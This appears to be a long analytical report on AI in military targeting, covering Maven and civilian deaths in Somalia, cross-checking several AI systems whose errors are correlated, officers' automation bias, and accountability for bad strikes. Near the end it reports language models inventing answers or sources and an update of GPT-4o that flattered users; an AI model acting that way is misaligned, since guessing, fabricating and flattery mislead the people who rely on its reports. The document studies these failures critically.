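In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a study of what happened to civilians in Somalia after Maven arrived. The Intercept's version is Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that month with the two years after it. The table adds deaths per strike to the counts that Bot Mutiny gives:

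| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

More frequent strikes explain most of the additional deaths. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 extra deaths. Chance alone could have produced the change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians. If the two shares were 14 and 21 per cent, the difference is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.14 × 0.86/64 + 0.21 × 0.79/153) ≈ 0.054, or about 5 points.

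Several other changes at about the same time could each have led to more strikes and more deaths without Maven. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired US general, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for targeting someone had changed dramatically. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules, and the comparison cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules.

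A convincing study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, and would consider whether units used the software for harder targets. But information about which strikes used Maven is classified. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. These figures also provide no good evidence that it increased harm per strike. However, if the software helped the military find more targets, as its designers intended, it could have increased civilian deaths even if it was no less accurate than the analysts.

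Palantir told reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The armed forces could test that claim if they kept records of which strikes used the software.

### Two gates and the artillery

Besides a track record, Hill and Blair want several independently developed AI systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, to work on the same problem. A "consensus" gate passes a recommendation only if the systems' outputs converge. A "disagreement" gate flags conflicting outputs for human scrutiny, because conflicts may reveal bad data or a hidden bias. Both gates work at machine speed, so people would not have to examine every output.

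The idea comes from field artillery, whose units fire only when independently calculated firing solutions match within a tolerance. If one soldier calculates a bearing of 69.8 degrees and another gets 69.9, the gun can fire. If the second soldier gets 96.8 instead, somebody has probably swapped two digits. The disagreement gate resembles how gunners adjust their fire. They expect the first round to miss, observe where it lands, and correct their aim until they are confident enough to fire in earnest.

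The comparison also shows the limits of the gates. Two soldiers who calculate a bearing separately will catch each other's arithmetic errors, but if an observer has sent them both the wrong location, they will agree on a bearing to the wrong place. At Minab, any number of models using the school's old classification in the targeting database could have agreed that it was a military building. Gunners can adjust their fire because somebody sees where the shell lands, but when two models disagree about a warehouse, the staff learn only that at least one is wrong, not which one.

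The gates also fit badly with Hill and Blair's reason for wanting AI. Hill and Blair value plans as unorthodox as Grant's, and several systems are least likely to agree on such plans. If Grant and Sherman had been two AI systems, the consensus gate would have blocked the plan to march on Vicksburg and sent it for scrutiny to a staff officer who, by Hill and Blair's own account, might not understand it. The gates are better suited to routine identification, where a strange answer is usually a mistake.

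### What agreement is worth when errors are shared

Whether two systems are a good check on each other depends on correlated error, the tendency of two sources to be wrong on the same cases. Imagine two systems that answer yes or no to the question whether a building holds ammunition, each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of cases. If one errs in 60 per cent of the cases where the other does, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 per cent. For the thousand decisions that the US Army hopes to make in an hour, this gives:

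| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Answers differ | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 10 ÷ 820 ≈ 1.2% | 60 ÷ 920 ≈ 6.5% |

Agreement still helps in the right-hand column, since an error rate of 6.5 per cent is better than the 10 per cent of a single system. But it is more than five times the rate a commander would expect if he assumed independence. He would have trouble noticing this, because shared errors also make the systems disagree less. The staff would have 80 conflicts to look into instead of 180, which might look like a sign that the systems had become more reliable.

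The effect is greater when the base rate is low. In the region with 30,000 fighters, a second system with the same error rates could check the 75,500 names that the first one flagged. If its errors were independent of the first system's, it would confirm 24,300 fighters and 2,425 others, so 91 per cent of the names it confirmed would be fighters. If it erred in 60 per cent of the cases where the first system did, it would confirm 25,800 fighters and 29,100 others, and the share of fighters would fall to 47 per cent.

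### Programs that fail together

People who work separately make many of the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested an engineering idea much like the consensus gate, which is to write several versions of a program and let the majority decide. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities worked from one specification, without communicating, to write programs that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, quotes the researchers as rejecting independence at the 99 per cent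 confidence level.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Forty-eight of their programs passed an initial test. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Still, majority voting greatly reduced failures. A single program failed in 387 cases on average, and a trio that took a majority vote failed in 131. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. So Hill and Blair are right that cross-checks can make opaque systems more reliable. But a commander who assumed that the programs' errors were independent would expect too much reliability, because an average trio would then have failed in only about 3 × (387 ÷ 1,000,000)² × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.45 of the million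 cases.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar shortfall in programs that twelve models wrote to solve 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43 per cent of the gain in reliability they would have achieved if they had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all three.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

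Language models also resemble each other in their direct answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the wrong answers. This 60 per cent measures how often wrong answers match, whereas the 60 per cent in the calculation above is how often one model is wrong when the other is. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

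*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates how much independent evidence the votes of several language models contain. The models had to decide which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, with an average error correlation of 0.56. At that level of accuracy, this correlation means that when one model errs, another errs too in about 60 per cent of cases. The paper treats *n* models with average error correlation *ρ* as equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent models, which for these three is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4. The formula does not measure how accurate the majority will be.

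Copies of the same model can be worth even less. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) describes a test in which models had to work out what players in a card game believed. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 32 per cent. But three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were worth 1.64 independent observers, while three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were worth only 1.11. When one copy of Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong, the others usually were too. A headquarters that switched to the better model would make fewer errors, but asking it three times would catch a smaller share of them.

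Cross-checking an answer with many models does not rule out a shared error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent he predicted from how often each pair of models failed together. Testing systems in pairs may therefore understate the chance that they are all wrong.

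None of these studies used military data, and most used questions with a short list of possible answers. Systems that share errors on a law exam may not share them on satellite images. Still, the studies show that having different developers is not enough reason to assume that systems make errors independently.

### Finding a check that errs differently

A second analyst might be a better check than a second model, because human forecasters' errors may be less correlated. Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 between his three models and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two people who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes would be the same for both. The human range also comes from a different study, so the gap may be partly due to the method. People's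 errors can also be correlated, as they were among Knight and Leveson's programmers. Two analysts who attended the same course and read the same database may also make the same mistakes.

Buying the checking model from a second company does not reliably prevent shared errors either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family shared as many errors with the model it was checking as one from the same family. Pairing a model that tended to withhold a verdict with one that readily gave one did help. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, which raised the amount of independent evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 models to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was still more accurate, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5, so a checker needs to be accurate enough as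 well as make different errors.

A headquarters can measure how often two of its systems make the same mistakes before it relies on their agreement. It could test both on 500 buildings whose contents it knows. If each system misjudges 50 buildings and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 5. If both are wrong on 30, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. With 500 buildings, chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. Like any track record, the test requires known answers, and its results may not hold in the next town.

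Using different evidence can make a cross-check more valuable than using different software. Two models that rely on the same database will repeat its mistakes, even if different teams built them. A radar track, a recent photograph or an informer's report can also be wrong, but usually for different reasons than an old database entry. An analyst who checks a new satellite image can catch an error shared by every model that relies on the old entry, provided she examines the image before seeing the models' answer and does not simply go along with it.

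## How officers respond to advice from machines and from human analysts

An analyst who compares a model's answer with a new satellite image is a useful check only if she rejects the answer when it is wrong and accepts it when it is right, and people can fail at either.

Automation bias is following a machine's advice when one could have known it was wrong. An officer who approves a strike on a hay cart because the detector labelled it a lorry makes an error of commission. If, because no alert appeared, he never looks for the lorries that the detector missed, he makes an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or when one would accept the same advice from a person.

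Suppose a system makes 100 nominations, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, and four officers review them:

| | Wrong nominations accepted (of 20) | Right nominations rejected (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 40 |
| Checks carefully | 2 | 4 |

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) argues that strong automation bias (accepting a machine's bad advice) rules out strong aversion (rejecting its good advice). This is true of an officer who accepts all the advice, but an officer who decides by tossing a coin often makes both errors, because his choice doesn't depend on whether the advice is good. A careful officer rarely makes either error, so he can be sceptical of the machine without wasting its good advice.

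Counts of how often officers accept a machine's wrong nominations or reject its right ones do not by themselves prove a bias for or against machines. An officer may accept a wrong nomination after checking everything he could, and an officer who rejects many right ones may be just as strict with human analysts.

### The Patriot batteries and the Vincennes

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. In April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

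The shooting down of a British Tornado by a US Patriot crew is a standard example of automation bias. A British inquiry found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. But they believed a missile was coming straight at them, and the Tornado had not answered their electronic request to identify itself. They probably could not have known in time that the software was wrong, and the army's training deserves at least part of the blame.

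Kahn and colleagues illustrate the opposite error, algorithm aversion, with the USS Vincennes's attack on an Iranian airliner. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification. This slightly overstates what Aegis did. It correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a descending aircraft with a military code. They seem to have misread the data, or confused it with other data, more than they distrusted it. The attack shows that a crew can make a terrible mistake despite having correct data, but it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because people can only reject advice they have understood.

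### Experiments with civilians

Researchers can separate distrust from confusion by giving two groups the same advice and changing only its supposed source. Results with civilians are mixed. In the best-known paper on algorithm aversion (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2014), people who had seen a formula make mistakes avoided it even when it forecast better than a person. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people often relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. It also describes a 1998 experiment in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought an "expert system" had produced it.

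Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result, as Collins reports in *Algorithm aversion*. Officers probably have more in common with these professionals than with lay people.

Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, found no general preference for human advice, but after receiving bad advice, people cut back more on automated advice than on human advice. A commander who stops using a detector after it misidentifies one hay cart, but keeps relying on an analyst who makes the same mistake, has badly calibrated trust if the detector and the analyst have otherwise equal records. He would have a better reason to stop using the detector if it made a mistake that no analyst would make, since that might be the first sign of a fault that affects every copy of the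 software.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and asked participants to judge proposed strikes using intelligence from either the system or human analysts. The University of Haifa's description of the planned project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left the result open. Officers might defer to software because it seems objective, or prefer analysts because they worry about software's limitations and who would answer for its errors.

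*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

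This is good evidence that the participants did not defer to the software more than to people, but weaker evidence that they were cautious enough. Suppose only 40 of 100 proposed strikes deserve approval, and officers approve 70 when the proposals come from analysts and 60 when they come from software. The officers are warier of the software than of the analysts, but they still wrongly approve at least 20 of its proposals.

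The extra reluctance when civilians were at risk can also be interpreted in two ways. Officers should be more careful when more lives are at stake, but that extra care should extend to the analysts' advice too, unless the software is worse than the analysts at judging such cases.

The reviewer may matter as well as the source of the advice, so the same nomination could pass or fail depending on who is on shift. According to a reader's summary of its tables, posted under Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support* found higher approval rates among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy.

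A preference for human or machine advice has no effect when people don't know which they are getting. According to the NZ Herald, intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether human analysts or software had produced the information, so a leader wary of software could not have known when to be cautious.

### West Point cadets and aircraft silhouettes

Researchers need a task with known answers to find out whether people can tell good advice from bad. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to classify aircraft as friendly or enemy by their wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

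After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft under a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds the person then received a recommendation and could change the answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Recommendations were randomly correct or incorrect.

The claim about testing influenced the cadets more than the source of the advice did. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it had not. Whether the adviser was an algorithm (6.5 per cent) or a person (6.1 per cent) made almost no difference. In the public sample, neither the source nor the testing had a significant effect.

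Kahn and colleagues see officers' greater reliance on "tested" advisers as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested source is usually sensible outside the experiment, but within it the claim was uninformative, because "tested" advisers were wrong as often as untested ones. The result therefore also shows a risk, since officers will probably rely more on a system if a supplier or a superior tells them it has passed extensive tests, whether or not the tests were any good.

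The paper's main figures need some untangling:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to the tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to the text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
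| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The switching rates in the text are about half those in the tables, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain why. One set may leave out some switches or divide them by a larger number of rounds. In both sets, the public switched 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as the cadets, so the comparison is more reliable than the rates themselves.

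The two rates of following wrong advice, 3.9 and 8.3 per cent, differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 per cent is 20 switches out of 516 rounds. That is close to the expected total of about 524 easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 easy rounds each × 4 of 9 equally likely conditions), so it probably includes rounds in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The 8.3 per cent covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and is adjusted for differences such as age and sex. It is the better estimate of how often a cadet would follow a wrong recommendation.

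The same arithmetic casts doubt on the finding that both groups rejected right advice about 45 per cent of the time. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, then the 229 cases that Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion are 89 per cent of them, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who had already given the right answer before the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected its advice. Since cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, this probably happened often. The 45 per cent is therefore a poor measure of aversion, and its similarity in the two groups is weak evidence that they were equally averse.

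### Why the comparison cannot show that training worked

In the study, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues suspect that training helped but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Defense One (2026), however, described the study as showing that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI.

The two groups differed in many ways besides training. West Point selects its students, and 236 of the 529 whom the course director invited volunteered to take part. Compared with the public, more of the students studied science or engineering (59 per cent against 36) and more were men (72 per cent against 43). The students were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice.

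The public sample also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI, but the experiment measured how people treat AI's advice, which could well have changed in three years.

After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, attitudes to it, age and sex, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 per cent lower, so these differences do not fully explain the result. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so if West Point's training helped, it probably did so in some way other than teaching facts about AI. The academy could test whether its AI course helps by randomly assigning half of a year group to take it before the experiment and the rest to take it afterwards.

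### Trainee gunners who ignored the labels

A simulation for the Australian Army tested a decision closer to combat. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote weapon. Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, for example with a rifle or a camera. The officers could shoot by clicking a mouse, but had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of a computer-vision model, and in some of these clips the labels were wrong.

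The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust what they see themselves more than second-hand information. They had also warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

If the published estimates for the sharper clips are read as an ordinary logit model, which converts a score into a probability, they imply that participants decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29 per cent when he held a camera, which means they usually shot him. A correct "camera" label could have prevented many of these mistakes if participants had heeded it.

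The experiment found no significant effect in those clips, but it had too few participants to rule one out. The estimated effect of a correct label was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.41 to 0.41. Correct labels could therefore have changed an even chance of deciding correctly to anything from 40 to 60 per cent. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison. Participants who ignored the labels might equally have ignored a comrade on the radio, so their behaviour does not necessarily show algorithm aversion.

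### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers attending that college and its naval counterpart about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), used a conjoint design, which varies several features of an imaginary system at once to find out which ones matter. Officers trusted the AI more if its purpose was non-lethal, if it was more precise, if humans kept a degree of control and if international bodies oversaw it. Lushenko concludes that this contradicts claims that members of the armed forces defer uncritically to machines.

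Lushenko's study shows that officers have sensible views about which systems to trust, but not whether they act on those views. In Kahn and colleagues' study, cadets scored 0.61 on a scale of trust in AI and the public scored 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice far less often. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have missed most of the difference between the two groups. An officer may sincerely tell a researcher that humans must stay in control and still approve a nomination at four in the morning without reading it. Lushenko also warns that people in the armed forces may adopt AI because their leaders expect it.

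### Approvals within seconds

These studies seem hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli officers approved Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds. Responsible Statecraft also describes approvals within seconds, but its source is +972, so it isn't independent evidence. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think that the early reports that officers had only seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

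The experiments do not refute the reports from Gaza, which describe officers in a very different situation. Participants in the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes for ten aircraft. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name would review 2,160 in a twelve-hour shift. He would be exhausted by the end, and each name he stopped to check would delay the rest. Survey participants can reject any number of strikes without delaying an operation or explaining themselves to a superior. They also know that researchers are studying them, which may make them more careful.

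The advice in Kahn and colleagues' experiment was also wrong half the time, whereas a system that a headquarters uses should be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. This fits the warning in Zerilli's book that people stop watching the most reliable software. The cadets also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, but an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box as soon as she looks at the video.

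An officer may approve a target within seconds because of orders rather than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an armed force's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote them. An officer ordered to clear 180 names an hour might distrust the software as much as any participant in *Black Box Warfare* and approve the names anyway. The experiments on what officers prefer and the reports of what their headquarters had them do could therefore both be right.

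None of these experiments tested errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system does not flag it. Kahn and colleagues say theirs could not, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Yet officials described this kind of error after the strike on the school at Minab, when some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence and it did not. Aversion to machine recommendations would not have helped them, because Maven gave them no warning to accept or reject.

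### Whether explanations improve judgement or only raise acceptance

In *Black Box Warfare*, explanatory information reduced aversion to the software and, according to the abstract that Schneier reproduces, led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations. The gap in approval between software and analysts could have narrowed because participants approved more of the strikes the software recommended or fewer of those the analysts recommended. Even if participants trusted the software more, they did not necessarily become better at spotting its mistakes.

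Suppose officers review the same 100 nominations as before, of which 80 are right. Without explanations they accept 70 per cent of the right ones and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. Explanations could then have either of these effects:

| | Right nominations accepted | Wrong nominations accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Explanations that improve judgement | 76 | 4 | 80 |
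| Explanations that only reassure | 64 | 16 | 80 |

A researcher could not tell the last two rows apart just by counting how many nominations officers accepted. She would need to include nominations she knew to be wrong, with explanations as fluent as those for the right ones.

A 2025 review of research on automation bias, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This supports Wood's doubts about explanations in combat, where users have no time to verify anything.

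It also suggests why the extra information in the Israeli study might have been useful. According to the same reader's summary, participants saw three pieces of source data behind each proposed strike. These are more like an analyst's list of evidence than an explanation of how the software works. An officer can check such sources, whereas a heatmap or a confidence score may change how he feels about the nomination without helping him judge whether it is right.

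## Punishment for misconduct, and whether accountability depends on it

An officer who checks the sources behind a nomination assumes that they exist. If an analyst has invented one, her superiors can reprimand her, take away her security clearance or end her career. Nobody can punish a language model in these ways for inventing a source, so the commander seems to have a reason to trust the analyst that he lacks with software. The strength of that reason depends on what accountability requires and on how often armed forces punish people for bad strikes and bad intelligence.

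### Accountability, cause, blame and liability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office, and the actor can be a person or an organisation. Consequences range from prison to bad publicity. Bovens requires only that they be possible, since a forum may examine an actor's conduct and approve of it.

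This definition is deliberately narrow. An army that publishes a report on a strike but answers no questions about it is transparent but not accountable. Bovens also separates accountability from control, which includes orders, budgets and other ways of directing people before they act. Engineers can control software tightly, but the software is not accountable to them because it has no duty to explain itself.

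In the imagined strike on a warehouse full of irrigation pumps, a five-year-old database entry, a model's score and an officer's decision to lower the threshold all helped cause the night watchman's death. Something without a mind can cause harm, as the faulty sensor on the Lion Air flight did. Blame is a moral judgement that someone should have acted differently, and an analyst with 40 files to review in an hour may deserve little of it. Liability is a legal duty to pay or accept a penalty, which the law sometimes imposes on people who did nothing wrong. The commander is accountable if he has to explain to a superior why he approved the strike, even if the superior then finds no fault.

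The four overlap in practice. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who describes holding someone to account as including establishing the facts and assigning causality and responsibility. A forum usually has to do that before it can decide on consequences. But the commander's duty to answer comes first and doesn't depend on what the forum finds.

### Why the threat of punishment might justify trust

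Suppose an analyst is tempted to skip a check that takes an hour. If *b* is what she would gain by skipping it, *p* the chance of being caught and *L* what she would then lose, the threat of punishment gives her a reason to do the check whenever *pL* is greater than *b*. If one skipped check in 200 is discovered, the penalty has to be worse for her than 200 hours of extra work. Losing her clearance would be that bad, but a mild telling-off probably wouldn't. A commander who knows that she could lose her clearance has a reason to rely on her that doesn't depend on her record.

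The threat of punishment can only influence conduct she controls, such as skipping checks or inventing sources, so it cannot stop her from honestly mistaking pumps for ammunition. If her superiors punish honest mistakes too, she may hedge every judgement or hide her errors, which would leave the commander worse off.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that nothing tempts machines to behave badly. That is convincing for a lorry detector, which doesn't skip images out of boredom. It is less convincing for language models, because developers can unintentionally reward them for guessing or for pleasing the user.

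### What punishment achieves, and what could replace it

Deterrence has no direct counterpart in software. Training penalises wrong answers by adjusting a model's parameters to make them less likely, which does not require the model to fear anything. An army can threaten the supplier with a penalty instead. Suppose fixing a known fault would cost the supplier $2 million, and investigators have a 10 per cent chance of tracing a bad strike to it. The penalty then has to exceed $20 million before fixing the fault becomes the cheaper choice. Better audit trails would raise the chance of tracing the fault, so a smaller penalty would be enough. But the contract also has to make the supplier responsible for the fault, or the supplier can disclaim responsibility, as Palantir did for the outdated intelligence on Minab.

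An army can remove a faulty model more easily than a dishonest analyst. It can withdraw the model from every headquarters on the same day, whereas dismissing the analyst protects only the headquarters where she worked. It also doesn't need to prove misconduct, because inaccuracy is reason enough to withdraw a model. But every headquarters then loses the model at once, and a targeting cell of 20 people that uses it to do the work of 2,000 could hardly keep working without it.

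Correction also works well for software, and even for people it often doesn't require punishment. Engineers can retrain a model and install the new version everywhere, although they then have to test it again because retraining may introduce other errors. An analyst who makes a mistake can take a course, but her colleagues won't automatically learn what she learned.

When a general reprimands an officer, he tells her that what she did was wrong, and she can understand him, feel ashamed, or protest that he is being unfair. Software can do none of these things. Withdrawing a model might express disapproval to the people who built or bought it, but then the army is condemning those people, not the model.

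Victims and their families may want an explanation, an admission of fault, compensation, and punishment for whoever was to blame. A government or a supplier can provide the first three without punishing any individual. If the night watchman's family wants the guilty person punished, deleting the model would be no substitute, and they might reasonably see it as a way of protecting the officer who lowered the threshold.

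Removing or correcting software protects future victims, much as removing or correcting a person does. Deterrence, condemnation and much of what past victims are due have to involve people or organisations.

### Invented sources and welcome conclusions

An analyst commits misconduct if she breaks a rule she knew or should have known, and could have followed. Suppose one informer has told her that the warehouse holds ammunition, and she writes that a second informer confirmed it. She knows there is no second informer, and she wants the commander to believe there is one. A language model that drafts the same sentence misinforms the commander just as badly, but it may have done so only because reports of this kind usually cite two sources.

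Developers' choices can encourage models to invent answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25 per cent chance of guessing correctly therefore scores 0.25 points on average by guessing and none by admitting that it doesn't know. If graders deducted half a point for a wrong answer, guessing would score 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.125 points on average, and the model would do better to admit that it doesn't know.

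OpenAI published a comparison of two of its 2025 models on short factual questions that illustrates the problem:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

A headquarters that compared only the number of right answers would choose o4-mini, even though it was wrong almost three times as often as the other model. Both models are now old and the questions had nothing to do with military intelligence, but a buyer could make the same mistake with any pair of models.

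Flattery can come from training too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model agreed with users too readily. The company later said it had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a larger role in training. It had released the update although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did. Users rated the flattering answers as better and placed more trust in the models that gave them. These users wanted advice on personal matters, so the figure may not apply to intelligence reports. But if commanders rate a model's summaries and the supplier trains the model on those ratings, it could learn to flatter commanders too.

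An analyst who tells the commander what he wants to hear may also be responding to rewards, such as praise or promotion. But she can recognise what she is doing and refuse, even if she loses the promotion, so it makes sense to blame her when she doesn't. In the case of GPT-4o, only the staff who changed the training and released the update could have decided differently. If a supplier hides a poor test result or an analyst signs a machine-written draft without checking that its sources exist, the misconduct is theirs, and their employers can punish them in the ordinary way.

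If a commander discovers an invented source, his conclusions should depend on whether an analyst or a model invented it. If the analyst did, she was willing to deceive him, and he has to recheck every report in which he took her word for something. If the model did, engineers can examine a few hundred of its drafts to estimate how often this happens. They can also write a program that looks up every cited report and rejects any draft that cites a nonexistent one. The program would not catch citations of real reports that fail to support the claim, so an analyst would still have to read the reports.

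### Penalties for Kunduz, Kabul and the Iraq estimate

Three failures show how uncertain punishment is even for people. On 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour and killed 42 people. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the crew had mistaken the hospital for an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had no ready access to the list during the attack. Hospital staff began alerting US officials about 11 minutes after the first shots, and the gunship kept firing for another 19 minutes.

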